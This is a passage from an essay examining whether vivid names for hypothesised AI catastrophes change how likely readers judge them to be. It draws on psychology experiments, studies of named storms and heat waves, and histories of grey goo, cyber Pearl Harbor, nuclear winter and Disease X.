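Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about a disease, "Hyposcenia-B", that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as tiredness, muscle aches and headaches, and others about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who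 only read about the same symptoms, those who tried to imagine having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to. Apparently, they took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they wouldn't catch it.

Every student in this study read the same invented name, so the symptoms must have caused the difference. This suggests that the effect of an AI name depends on what it helps readers picture. "The treacherous turn" brings to mind a familiar kind of betrayal, which is easy to picture. "The sharp left turn" brings to mind a car, which doesn't help readers picture what Soares predicts. Readers who try to picture his prediction and fail may judge it less likely, even if his argument is sound.

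### Support theory and unpacking

An AI name may also change how likely people think AI catastrophe is in general, by unpacking it. The best-known account of unpacking is Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people judge the probability of descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of *support*, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A happens and not B is

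P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

When a description lists specific possibilities, its support is the sum of the support for each one. That sum is at least as great as the support for a general description of the same possibilities, because people reading the general description may overlook some of them or not give them their full weight.

Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students about the causes of death of Americans. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave them an average probability of 58%. Those who judged the parts separately gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, students gave the general description 32%, while accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes totaled 53%. All the parts add up to 126%, although they cover every death exactly once.

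Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 for a reader and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9. She will give a catastrophe a probability of 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. She is then asked about "a foom, a treacherous turn or some other AI catastrophe". If foom has a support of 0.5, the treacherous turn 0.6 and the rest 0.7, the total is 1.8, and she will answer 1.8 / (1.8 + 9) = 17%, though the question covers the same outcomes. If the good outcomes are also listed separately and this raises their support from 9 to 12, her answer falls to 1.8 / (1.8 + 12) = 13%. These supports are invented, and the 17% answer is not necessarily a mistake.

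In this example, the names are only short entries in a list, and two full sentences describing the scenarios would presumably have added at least as much support. But names make such a list easier to write, and writers on AI risk have coined many more names for disasters than for successes, so bad outcomes are easier to unpack than good ones.

### Atypical examples

Unpacking a description into examples doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, compared a general description, such as death from disease, with two longer versions. One listed typical examples, such as heart disease and cancer, and the other listed less typical ones, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis. Both ended with "any other disease". The typical examples didn't change people's probability estimates,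 and the atypical ones lowered them, even though every version covered all diseases.

Both results are a problem for the original version of support theory, in which a list can't have less support than the general description. Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people already think of heart disease and cancer when they read "disease", so mentioning them adds nothing. Reading about pneumonia and cirrhosis instead makes people think of those and similar conditions and give too little weight to heart disease and cancer, which kill far more people.

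The AI names could have the same effect. If a member of the public hears "an AI catastrophe" and thinks of hackers using AI to shut down a power grid, a question about "a foom or some other AI catastrophe" may make her think of science-fiction events instead and give a lower estimate. The same question might raise the estimate of someone in the field who already takes foom seriously but hadn't been thinking about it. People therefore can't infer one audience's reaction to a name from another's.

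### When a vivid name should raise or lower an estimate

Based on these results, a vivid name is most likely to raise a reader's credence in an event if it brings to mind a sequence of steps that she can easily picture and had not already taken into account. A noticeable change is also more likely if she is undecided, since a small influence shifts credence most near the middle of the scale, and if she mostly sees the name in sentences that treat the event as real and reads them without asking whether they are true. "The treacherous turn" best meets these conditions for a newcomer who has read Bostrom's story and nothing by his critics.

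A vivid name is more likely to lower a reader's credence if she tries to imagine the event and can't, or if the name draws her attention to one strange scenario and away from more ordinary ones she would otherwise have thought of. "The sharp left turn" may have the first problem and "foom" the second. A reader who takes the name as a sign of speculation may also discount the claims around it, much as Riesthuis and Woods's participants marked down repeated statements once they had recognised them as opinions.

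Most of these effects no longer apply to a specialist who has already pictured the scenario, heard the objections and written down a probability. Repetition could still have an effect, but that effect shrinks with each encounter, and in the experiment by Riesthuis and Woods one repetition added only about three points out of a hundred. If names have changed specialists' views by much more than that, either these small effects accumulate over years, which no experiment has been long enough to detect, or names influence specialists through something other than familiarity and ease.

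## Studies of named storms and heat waves

The critique is about how people judge a hazard that has a name but has not yet arrived, and researchers who study weather warnings have tested something similar. They randomly assign people to read a forecast of a storm or heat wave with or without a name, then ask how severe they expect it to be. Because forecasters name only some real storms, researchers can also compare how people respond to named and unnamed storms outside a survey.

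### Named and unnamed forecasts

Rainear, Lachlan and Lin (2016), in *What's in a #Name?*, tested the kind of winter storm name that Maiers had written about. They showed 407 American undergraduates a mock tweet from The Weather Channel forecasting up to a foot of snow in parts of New England. Depending on the group, the tweet called the storm "the Winter Storm", Winter Storm Bill or Winter Storm Zelus. The researchers expected "Bill", which came from a list of hurricane names, to make winter storms seem more severe. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average severity was 4.66 with no name, 4.73 with "Bill" and 4.70 with "Zelus", and differences this small easily arise by chance. A study of this size would probably miss a true effect of d = 0.2, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. Their 2017 paper, also called *What's in a #Name?*, again reported no difference.

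The researchers had also expected "Zelus" to make The Weather Channel seem less credible. In UConn Today's *The Impact of Winter Storm Names*, Rainear recalled that Winter Storm Nemo in 2013 had prompted many jokes about the cartoon fish, and he thought such jokes might reduce trust in the forecasters. The students trusted The Weather Channel about equally whichever tweet they saw. This is mild evidence against the fear that a silly name such as "foom" discredits the people who use it, although one odd name in one tweet is a weak test.

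In a second experiment, names made a storm seem slightly less severe. Rainear, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *The Weather Channel Heuristic* (published as *Don't Sleep On It*), showed 211 students a mock government Twitter feed about a tropical storm off Texas. The average severity rating was 7.01 when the storm had no name, 6.83 when it was "Sam" and 6.60 when it was "Sabastian", which the researchers had chosen as the more emotional name. The version students saw accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their ratings. The researchers suggest that students who read about an unnamed storm had nothing else to judge it by and so remembered the terrible storms they had seen on television. They also suggest there may be a "sleeper effect", in which a vivid name starts to influence people only some weeks later. They didn't test either idea.

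Both experiments used students at American universities. Summers, Taylor and colleagues ran a much larger one in 2023 for *How concerning is Lucifer?*, with 2,152 adults in England and 1,981 in Italy. The samples roughly matched each country's regional make-up. That summer journalists had been calling two European heat waves Cerberus and Charon, after figures from the Greek underworld. Participants imagined receiving a warning the following summer that a heat wave was about to reach their country. In England the warning called it "Heatwave Lucifer", "Heatwave Arnold" or just "a heatwave". In Italy, where the media name the area of high pressure and not the heat itself, the warning attributed the heat wave to anticyclone Lucifero or anticyclone Arnold, or gave no cause. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how severe they expected the heat wave to be, how concerned they would be and how much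 they would trust the warning.

Among the 1,679 people in England who could remember the temperatures that June, those who read "Lucifer" were 4.8 points more concerned than those who read no name. "Arnold" raised concern by 2.9 points, a difference that was only borderline significant. The name explained 0.7% of the variation in concern, and adding people's age, sex and views on climate change and hot weather raised this to 26%. In that fuller analysis, "Lucifer", the most menacing name in the study, added about 6 points of concern, and each extra point on a five-point scale of worry about climate change went with about the same increase.

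The Italians were no more concerned about Lucifero than about an unnamed heat wave, but they were about 2 points less concerned about Arnold than about the other two. Italian media have given heat waves names from myth and ancient history for more than a decade. Summers and colleagues suggest that Italians took an ordinary name as a sign that this heat wave would be mild. If they are right, Arnold lowered concern because it differed from the names Italians were used to, and the same name can raise concern slightly in one country and lower it in another.

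In both countries, names had no effect on how likely people said they were to protect themselves from the heat. Andrea Taylor, one of the researchers, later wrote an article for the public, *Should the UK name heatwaves like storms?* (2025). According to its headline, naming "won't make people take them more seriously". That claim is fair for Italy but a little too strong for England.

A newer experiment found that names lowered concern. In *Effects of naming heatwaves on risk perception and protective behaviour*, Sprengholz, Bruckmann and Wolstein (2025) asked 272 Germans over 60 to read a newspaper notice about a coming heat wave, which was called Anton, called Antonio or left unnamed. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that a name would increase perceived risk. Instead, those who read a name rated the risk to their health about half a point lower on a seven-point scale (d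 = −0.28) and were less inclined to cool their homes beforehand. Because the researchers had planned to look for an increase, the decrease needs confirming. If names had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The participants had volunteered for a series of surveys about heat, so they may have known the subject unusually well.

Sprengholz and colleagues offer several explanations. Names may make heat waves seem like normal weather, especially in Europe, where meteorologists have long named harmless low-pressure systems. People may assume that experts are watching a named heat wave closely, and feel safer. Or they may think that naming hot weather is an exaggeration and discount the warning.

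The table compares each named version with the unnamed one. Only the German researchers reported d, and the other values were calculated from the averages and margins of error in the papers.

| Experiment | What people rated | Names | Approximate effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainear and colleagues, US students | severity | Bill, Zelus | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Lin and colleagues, US students | severity | Sam, Sabastian | −0.13, −0.28 |
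| Summers and colleagues, England | concern | Lucifer, Arnold | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Summers and colleagues, Italy | concern | Lucifero, Arnold | no clear difference, −0.1 (compared with both other groups) |
| Sprengholz and colleagues, Germany | risk to health | Anton or Antonio | −0.28 |

These effects are small and not all in the same direction. They are much smaller than the 0.54 that "Depathapy" added to satisfaction with an explanation.

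Claim (c), however, is about credence rather than severity or concern. Each of the three earlier studies included at least one question closer to credence. The American students judged how likely they were to be affected by winter storms, or how likely the tropical storm was to do damage. The English participants said how much they would trust the warning, and the Italian participants said how reliable they thought the forecast was. Named hazards did not score significantly higher than unnamed ones on any of these questions.

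### Heat wave Zoe

Participants in these experiments knew that no storm was coming, but Seville, in southern Spain, has named real heat waves since 2022 under a scheme called proMETEO Sevilla. Its forecasters use decades of local weather and death records to predict how many extra people a heat wave will kill, and categorise it accordingly. Only heat waves in category 3, the highest, with predicted deaths at least 30% above normal, can be named. The first, Zoe, lasted from 22 to 27 July 2022, with daytime temperatures above 43°C. The organisers did not announce its name until 24 July. Other governments soon tried similar schemes. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the weather services of Greece, Israel and Cyprus had jointly named a severe heat wave "Cleon" in 2023.

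Metzger, Baharav and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs and behaviors associated with the first named heat wave in Seville*, surveyed 2,022 adults online about two months after heat wave Zoe. Six percent could supply the name themselves, and another 26% said they remembered it when the survey mentioned it. After adjustment for age, sex, income and health, the 6% reported taking more precautions than people who didn't remember the name. On average, they reported 0.27 more of five ways of avoiding heat, such as staying indoors, and 0.26 more of three ways of helping or warning others.

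The researchers could not assign people at random to remember Zoe, though, and someone who worries about heat is more likely both to read about it and to draw the curtains. If people who follow heat warnings closely take one more precaution than everybody else, and make up half of those who remember the name but only a tenth of those who don't, then those who remember it will report 0.4 more precautions on average, even if the name has no effect. Such a difference is plausible in Spain, where a separate survey, *Heat Wave Beliefs and Behaviors in Southern Spain*, found that people who thought heat was no danger to them were somewhat less likely to protect themselves.

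Metzger and colleagues planned to compare Seville and Córdoba, which the campaign targeted, with cities it did not target. But news of the name spread so widely that people elsewhere remembered it almost as often, and the researchers had to combine the groups, which made the test weaker. The study also had no group that heard the same warnings without the name. The researchers state that their data can't show causes. Some of them were affiliated with the Adrienne Arsht-Rockefeller Foundation Resilience Center, which helped to run the scheme.

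### When named events really are more dangerous

The Seville survey also asked whether named weather events are more dangerous than unnamed ones. About 52% of those who recognised "Zoe" when prompted agreed, compared with 40% of those who did not. Metzger and colleagues take this as early evidence that names make heat waves seem more dangerous. But the difference didn't appear among people who remembered the name without help, who presumably knew it best. It could come from people who tend to say yes to whatever a survey asks, since they would both claim to remember Zoe and agree that named events are more dangerous.

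Whatever its source, this belief was correct, because Seville names only the deadliest heat waves. A name there has a likelihood ratio well above 1, as in the example of the imaginary weather office, and a resident who closes her shutters on hearing it reasons well. But few residents seem to have known the rule. Only 15% of people surveyed picked the scheme's category system out of six options, slightly fewer than if everybody had guessed.

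Other naming schemes also select which storms to name. According to *Storm naming and forecast communication* (Charlton-Perez, Vukadinovic Greetham and Hemingway, 2019), the British and Irish weather services name a storm when it could bring warnings in their top two categories over a wide enough area. Maiers could not find The Weather Channel's criteria in 2014, but the channel had a threshold by the time Rainear discussed it with UConn Today. That threshold was based on official warnings and on how many people and how large an area a storm would affect.

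This makes the English experiment harder to interpret. People there have heard official storm names since 2015, so someone who reads "Heatwave Lucifer" may reasonably infer that somebody thought it serious enough to name. The label still caused the extra 5 points of concern, but part of that rise may have been warranted. An experimenter could separate the effect of the name itself from the effect of this inference by telling participants that a computer had assigned the names at random. If their concern still rose, the name itself would be responsible. The same inference would not be justified for "the treacherous turn", which did not have to meet a severity threshold to be named.

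Selective naming can also mislead people about unnamed events. Newcastle University (2017) described how the British naming rule at first concentrated on wind, so heavy rain could cause floods without getting a name. The Met Office, the national weather service, later relaxed this rule. People blamed Storm Frank for severe flooding just after Christmas 2015, although the water came from earlier, unnamed rain. This is a real case of the error in claim (a), because people attributed separate events to the one that had a name. A field that names a few dramatic AI failures might misattribute its accidents in the same way.

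### Storm Doris

Storm Doris crossed Britain and Ireland on 23 February 2017. Charlton-Perez and colleagues compared motorway traffic in central England that day with traffic on 12 February 2014, when a similar unnamed storm had passed over the same area. Traffic fell during both storms. The drop began during the morning rush hour for Doris, and by 10 a.m. traffic was much lighter than usual, whereas it began only after the rush hour for the unnamed storm.

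The name may have made people take the warnings more seriously and stay at home. Drivers may instead have responded to the wind, since Doris's strongest gusts reached much of the region between mid-morning and early afternoon, while those of the 2014 storm came from early afternoon into the evening. Overturned vehicles also closed parts of two motorways on the evening of the 2014 storm, which reduced traffic regardless of the warnings. With only one named storm and one unnamed storm, three years apart, the researchers cannot tell these explanations apart, and they present the comparison as preliminary.

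Their evidence on how the name spread is stronger. On 23 and 24 February, more than 40% of the tweets about extreme weather in their sample mentioned Doris. Newspapers used the name in stories about two parliamentary by-elections and a Scottish football club's training schedule. This supports the first half of claim (b), that names spread and become familiar, though the tweets don't show that people feared the storm.

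On 1 February, the *Daily Mail* ran the headline "The Wrath of Doris: 80mph Winds Set To Batter UK". "Doris" was the next name on the official list, but the Met Office had only issued warnings and never named that storm. Charlton-Perez and colleagues call the episode "False Doris" and advise forecasters to be careful how they talk about winter weather, given how eager the press is for named storms. In this case, having a name ready made a possible storm sound like an actual one, even though Met Office spokespeople had spoken conditionally in the same articles.

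### The dispute over female hurricane names

The best-known claim about storm names is that hurricanes with women's names kill more people. Jung, Shavitt and colleagues (2014) argued in *Female hurricanes are deadlier than male hurricanes* that people take a storm with a feminine name less seriously and so prepare less. Science News' *Stereotypes might make 'female' hurricanes deadlier* reports estimates based on 94 Atlantic hurricanes between 1950 and 2012. A severe hurricane caused an average of about 15 deaths if its name was masculine and about 42 if it was feminine. If names did have such a large effect on deaths, they could plausibly change opinions about AI too.

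Critics soon pointed out that almost all Atlantic hurricanes had women's names until the late 1970s, so most of the men's names in the data belong to later storms. Forecasts, buildings and evacuation plans probably improved over the same decades. Suppose names had no effect, and hurricanes killed 40 people each before 1979 and 10 each afterwards. If there were equal numbers of storms in each period, and all the earlier storms and half the later ones had women's names, storms with women's names would average 30 deaths and those with men's names 10. *Female hurricane names*, a critique from a University of Richmond blog, adds that the original researchers found no effect across all storms and reported one only for the most damaging.

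According to Snopes, Jung and colleagues defended their analysis by replying that their model included the number of years since each storm. Summers and colleagues cite two researchers who re-examined the records and found no effect after controlling for the change in naming practice. *Count the tempestuous assumptions* (2014), Improbable Research's running list of the arguments, later added one by the economist Gary Smith, who called the original statistics questionable. Nobody has proved that there is no effect, but few people should raise their estimate of the power of names because of these deaths.

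Jung and colleagues also ran six experiments, with 745 students and 516 online volunteers, in which people judged hurricanes with feminine names to be less intense and less risky than those with masculine names. These experiments avoid the problem with dates, but they mainly compare masculine and feminine names rather than test the effect of adding a name. One of them, with 108 participants, also included a hurricane without a name.

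The same difficulty affects attempts to measure the influence of "foom" from changes in opinion. The names for AI catastrophes spread while AI systems were becoming far more capable. If people came to think an AI catastrophe more likely over those years, the spread of the names would be correlated with that change even if the advances in AI had caused all of it.

### From heat waves to AI

The weather experiments are the closest available to the one needed to test the critique, but their participants were told that a heat wave or storm was coming and asked how bad it would be. Almost everyone in England is already sure that there will be more heat waves, so the name "Lucifer" could hardly have made anyone more confident of that. People who hear about foom have to decide whether it will ever happen, and a name could affect that judgment even if it barely affects how severe a familiar hazard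 seems.

Familiarity with a subject may also weaken the effect of a name. English participants' experience of hot summers and views on climate change predicted their concern far better than the name did. Newcomers to AI risk have no comparable experience, and a name might partly take its place. Specialists who have spent years on the arguments are more like the English participants, because they have many other reasons for their opinions. If this is right, the weather results are a better guide to how specialists would react than to how newcomers would.

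Meteorologists mostly use people's names, which don't describe the weather, whereas "the treacherous turn" describes what is supposed to happen. NPR's *What Is The Psychological Effect Of Naming Storms?* covered the psychologist Nick Epley's finding that naming a storm makes people attribute human qualities to it, including intentions. This is a mistake with storms, but people who argue about the treacherous turn disagree partly on whether it would be a mistake with an advanced AI system. "Lucifer" is the weather name most like Bostrom's, because both suggest malice, and it produced the largest increase in the table of experiments, though still a small one.

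Disagreement about AI could weaken or reverse the effect of a name. Weather warnings have authority because forecasters are usually right about next week, and some of that authority can extend to the name of a weather event. Someone who knows that AI researchers disagree may give a name little weight, or may see it as one side's term and trust the claim less. The Germans who perhaps found a named heat wave exaggerated reacted somewhat similarly, even though nobody disputes that hazard.

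Finally, Italians could treat "Arnold" as a sign of mild weather because they had seen many named heat waves and knew what the usual names were like. Nobody has similar experience with fooms. Readers deciding how seriously to take a name like "foom" have to rely on what they know about other names, and most named disasters that people remember actually happened.

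## Named catastrophes outside AI that had not happened

"Grey goo", "cyber Pearl Harbor", "nuclear winter" and "Disease X" all named catastrophes that had not happened when the names were coined. The names are old enough that what people feared and funded can be compared with the evidence they had at the time. Nobody randomly assigned people to hear these names, as researchers did with names for storms and heat waves, so these cases can't measure the effect of a name. They do show what can happen to a name over years of public use.

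### Grey goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler used the term "grey goo" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things atom by atom. In his worst case, somebody would release a machine smaller than a bacterium that could copy itself from ordinary materials, and its descendants might consume living things faster than anyone could stop them. A machine that copied itself every thousand seconds would double its numbers 36 times in ten hours, producing more than 68 billion machines. Bacteria show that tiny things can copy themselves, but nobody had built such a machine or knew how to.

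Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, recalled that he had feared readers would be so excited by the benefits of nanotechnology, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's view of the field. That year he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that factories that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires, although no physical law forbids one.

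Drexler, who coined the name, partly blamed it. He wished he had picked a "less appealingly alliterative term", and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have had a lower profile. This supports the first half of claim (b), that a name spreads further than a plain description would, but it is only his guess about what would have happened. He also blamed his description, and would have started sooner with a picture of a desktop machine that had a fan and small rubber feet and was no more mobile than a printer.

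It is less clear that the name made anyone think grey goo more likely. In Drexler's account, fear of grey goo hampered public debate, but it also led researchers who wanted to protect their own fields to deny, wrongly, that his original ideas were possible. If so, the name strengthened some people's beliefs and weakened others'. Although grey goo became famous, it does not seem to have made most people expect the worst. In a telephone survey of 1,536 Americans that Cobb and Macoubrie published in 2004, respondents knew little about nanotechnology and expected more benefits than risks. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. Meanwhile, American federal spending on nanotechnology roughly doubled between 2001 and 2004.

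### Cyber Pearl Harbor

A cyber Pearl Harbor is a surprise attack through computer networks that causes catastrophic physical damage, for example by shutting down power and water supplies. The name compares it to Japan's 1941 attack on the American fleet. The security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012.

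Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, and Michael Middleton traced the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" from 1991 to 2016 in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019). Its meaning hardly changed, and the attack was always supposed to be imminent. Government officials did the most to spread the fear, and news media uncritically repeated their claims, which were often vague about who would attack and often had no supporting evidence. Experts in universities and industry objected, according to C4ISRNET's *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019), but officials carried on. This closely matches the critique, because the warning circulated for decades without the predicted event occurring, and that did not seem to count against it.

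Since no such attack had happened, Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, used blackouts, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina to estimate what a large cyberattack might do. He concluded in a later version of the paper that the doom scenarios were unrealistic and expressed an old fear of technology getting out of control. His method gives people something to reason from besides the name, but the comparison is rough because engineers who repair power lines after a storm can expect them to stay up, whereas an attacker may strike again.

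Hackers can attack a power grid through a computer. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Operators restored it within hours, and the attack was far smaller than Pearl Harbor.

The worst effect of the name "cyber Pearl Harbor" may have been to draw attention away from other threats. In 2016 Russian hackers interfered in the American presidential election without damaging any infrastructure. Many people argued afterwards that the fixation on physical catastrophe had left the United States watching for the wrong kind of attack. This could happen even if every official had assigned a sensible probability to a cyber Pearl Harbor. As in the detective's mistake with Mortimer Snodgrass, one vivid possibility took up time that should have gone to others.

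It is harder to say whether the name caused the fear. Reid, in a dissertation on why people's view of cyber conflict seems disconnected from its history, traces the fear to how hard it is to tell offensive operations from defensive ones. If that is right, officials would have been afraid whatever they called the attack. A Cato Institute commentary described the cybersecurity legislation in the American defence act for 2021 as the most significant to date, but Congress also had three decades of actual intrusions to respond to.

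The comparison to Pearl Harbor has sometimes been useful. Goldman, Arquilla and colleagues put together a collection of essays for the Naval Postgraduate School, which trains American officers. One essay is about the cyber Pearl Harbor, and another covers the analogy from an attacker's point of view. A planner who asks why Japan attacked and why American intelligence missed it is reasoning from the details of a real event, unlike a politician who only wants an audience to picture burning ships.

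### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* (1984) credits the phrase to Richard Turco, one of the scientists who calculated the effect.

People had studied the danger before it was called nuclear winter. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the American military, assessed the environmental effects of nuclear war in 1966, but the study was classified, according to *Nuclear Winter Theory*, a short history. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a paper on smoke from the fires a nuclear war would start. They did not estimate how much the smoke would cool the Earth, but Congress held hearings in response.

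Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, then estimated temperatures using methods previously applied to volcanic eruptions. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war would lower land temperatures to about −20°C after a month. The astronomer Carl Sagan, a co-author and television celebrity, publicized the danger in the popular media in October, two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Public interest was much greater than in 1982, but nobody can tell how much the name contributed, because the public received it together with a frightening new number and a famous spokesman.

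The early model was seriously flawed because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, left out feedbacks and dealt poorly with the rain that would wash out some of the smoke. Better models in the mid-1980s often gave smaller effects, and some people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the theory was dead and buried in the "semantic potter's field" beside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He treated the name as one more alarming slogan, and a reader who agreed might have seen no need to look at the new calculations.

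Those calculations did not refute the theory. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, reviewed the scientific and policy literature and found that most of the later Cold War studies still predicted significant global effects. Improved models in the early 1990s predicted that land temperatures would fall by 10 to 20°C on average. An internal 1983 study at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, whose scientists were among the theory's harshest public critics, predicted cooling of up to 30°C over the continents, according to a document release reposted by Portside (2024). The danger was better founded than Seitz allowed, though probably less extreme than first estimated.

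The US Defense Nuclear Agency, Department of Energy and National Science Foundation all funded studies of nuclear winter, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to review the science. Science Musings (1986) reported that researchers burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles that year and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure how much sunlight it blocked. A named hypothesis ought to prompt this kind of preparatory work, since the researchers were measuring one of the quantities on which the forecast depended.

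Changes in policy are harder to find. People mostly used nuclear winter to support what they already believed. Sagan wanted the world's arsenals cut below a threshold of between 500 and 2,000 warheads. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in favour of his missile defence programme, and the Pentagon concluded that it strengthened the case for existing policy. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that it led to arms reductions. Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took it far more seriously than Reagan's government did. It is hard to establish what Soviet leaders thought in private. American intelligence analysts admitted in December 1984, a few months before Gorbachev took power, that they did not know, according to *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, a report published by The Black Vault.

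Interest in nuclear winter then collapsed, although on the critique's account a familiar name should have kept the fear alive. By 1987 only one or two substantial papers were appearing each year, and between 1994 and 2006 there were practically none. The name was still catchy, and nobody had disproved the main finding. Scouras and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the end of the Cold War. Part of the loss of concern was reasonable. Suppose somebody thinks a large nuclear war would have a 0.5 probability of causing a nuclear winter, and she lowers her probability of such a war from 0.10 to 0.02. Her probability of a nuclear winter should then fall from 0.05 to 0.01, even though she has learned nothing new about smoke.

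Concern revived in 2007, when scientists used newer climate models to study a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They predicted global cooling of about 1.25°C for years and 10% less rain and snow. A war large enough to put as much smoke into the air as the Cold War scenarios did would cool the planet by seven or eight degrees. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied the same India–Pakistan scenario and found only modest effects. The two sides disagree mainly about how much fuel the cities contain and whether it would burn fiercely enough to send soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't remove it. A team at Livermore later found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but for a shorter time than the earlier studies.

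The name complicates this dispute because two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether a "nuclear winter" would occur. The Los Alamos team reported that none of its simulations produced a nuclear winter, although some showed a small, statistically significant cooling in the first few years. Scouras and colleagues write that the term is most appropriate for a large fall in temperature, but for brevity they also use it for modest ones. This supports claim (a), that a name can make different outcomes look like one thing. Ross notes that since 2007 researchers have cared less about whether a war crosses the vague threshold for a nuclear winter and more about how much damage it would do to food supplies and the climate.

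The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, found uncertainty at every step from the explosions to the harm people would suffer, and noted that many older studies assumed far larger arsenals than exist today. Both the scientists who take nuclear winter seriously and their critics can therefore point to calculations. Over four decades, expert opinion about nuclear war's effects on the climate has followed the models much more closely than the name "nuclear winter".

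### Disease X

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) published its list of diseases that most urgently needed research, which included "Disease X" alongside Ebola and Zika (Healio, *WHO prioritizes 'Disease X' in R&D blueprint*, 2018). The WHO defined Disease X as the knowledge that a germ not yet known to cause disease in humans could cause a serious international epidemic. In the philosophers' terms, it is a named catch-all, with no mechanism and no predicted date.

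The evidence for such a danger was strong. SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012 both came from viruses that doctors had never seen in people. Anthony Fauci, then the head of the American institute for infectious diseases, told CNN (2018) that what hits us is more often than not something we did not anticipate. A list of only known diseases would direct researchers to those diseases, so the extra entry was meant to encourage work that would help against any disease, known or unknown, such as vaccine methods that scientists can adapt quickly. It is hard to know how much of that work the name prompted, since funders had other reasons to support it.

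Less than two years later, a previously unknown coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which fitted the WHO's description. The new disease got its own name and entry, and Disease X is still on the list in the WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts*. Disease X can never become a known disease, because an identified pathogen no longer fits the definition.

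Some people nevertheless took Disease X for a particular disease. Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO warns against Disease X* said that it did not exist, but the Chinese broadcaster CGTN ran the headline *WHO enlists 'Disease X' among most dangerous epidemics*. The confusion was worse in January 2024, when the World Economic Forum held a session called "Preparing for Disease X" at its annual meeting in Davos. Social media users claimed that the disease was real, or that powerful people were planning to release it as an excuse for new lockdowns. In December 2024 journalists gave the name to an outbreak of unexplained illness in the Panzi district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The outbreak turned out to be largely malaria and common respiratory infections made worse by malnutrition.

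The rumours about Davos are a clear case of reification. The name "Disease X" can make it seem suspicious that officials were preparing for a disease before anyone had caught it, but the suspicion has no basis once the name is replaced with its full description, an illness that nobody had identified yet. A phrase like "unknown pathogens" would have made the rumour less plausible. The name can't be the whole cause, though, because it had been in use for six years. In the meantime there had been a pandemic, with lockdowns that many people resented, and a good deal of distrust of the organisations involved. The critique would also predict that the people who spread the rumour became more worried about natural epidemics, but they became suspicious of officials instead.

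The WHO chose a dull placeholder name, published a definition and warned that its list did not indicate the most likely causes of the next epidemic, all precautions that a critic of "foom" might ask for. People who had never read the definition still misunderstood the name, much as the psychiatrists' manual was misused despite its warnings.

### Why famous names are a biased sample

All four names are famous, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose writers coin 100 names for possible disasters, of which 20 make people more worried and 80 have no effect. Ten of the 20 become famous, because worried people repeat them, but only two of the 80 do. A historian who studies the 12 famous names will find that 10 of them, or 83%, made people more worried, although only 20% of all the names did. This is *selection bias*, a distortion that arises when the way cases enter a sample is related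 to what the researcher wants to measure. Studying the 12 more closely can't correct it, and most of the other 88 have left no record.

A list of catastrophes that had not happened is also biased in the critique's favour, because it leaves out the warnings that came true and so makes names seem more misleading than they are. Before 2008 some economists warned of an American "housing bubble", and after the crash nobody needed to ask whether the name had made them believe in something unreal. The fact that a catastrophe has not happened can also be weak evidence against it. Grey goo has not occurred since it was named in 1986, but nobody has been able to build the machines. Nuclear winter has not occurred because there has been no large nuclear war, so its absence tells us almost nothing about the effects of the smoke.

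The historical record also has better evidence about how much attention named catastrophes received than about how probable people thought they were. Lawson and Middleton studied what officials and journalists said, while Scouras and colleagues counted scientific papers and left the public's response to future research. None of them measured people's beliefs before and after they learned a name. An official can talk often about a cyber Pearl Harbor to get a larger budget without thinking it any more probable.

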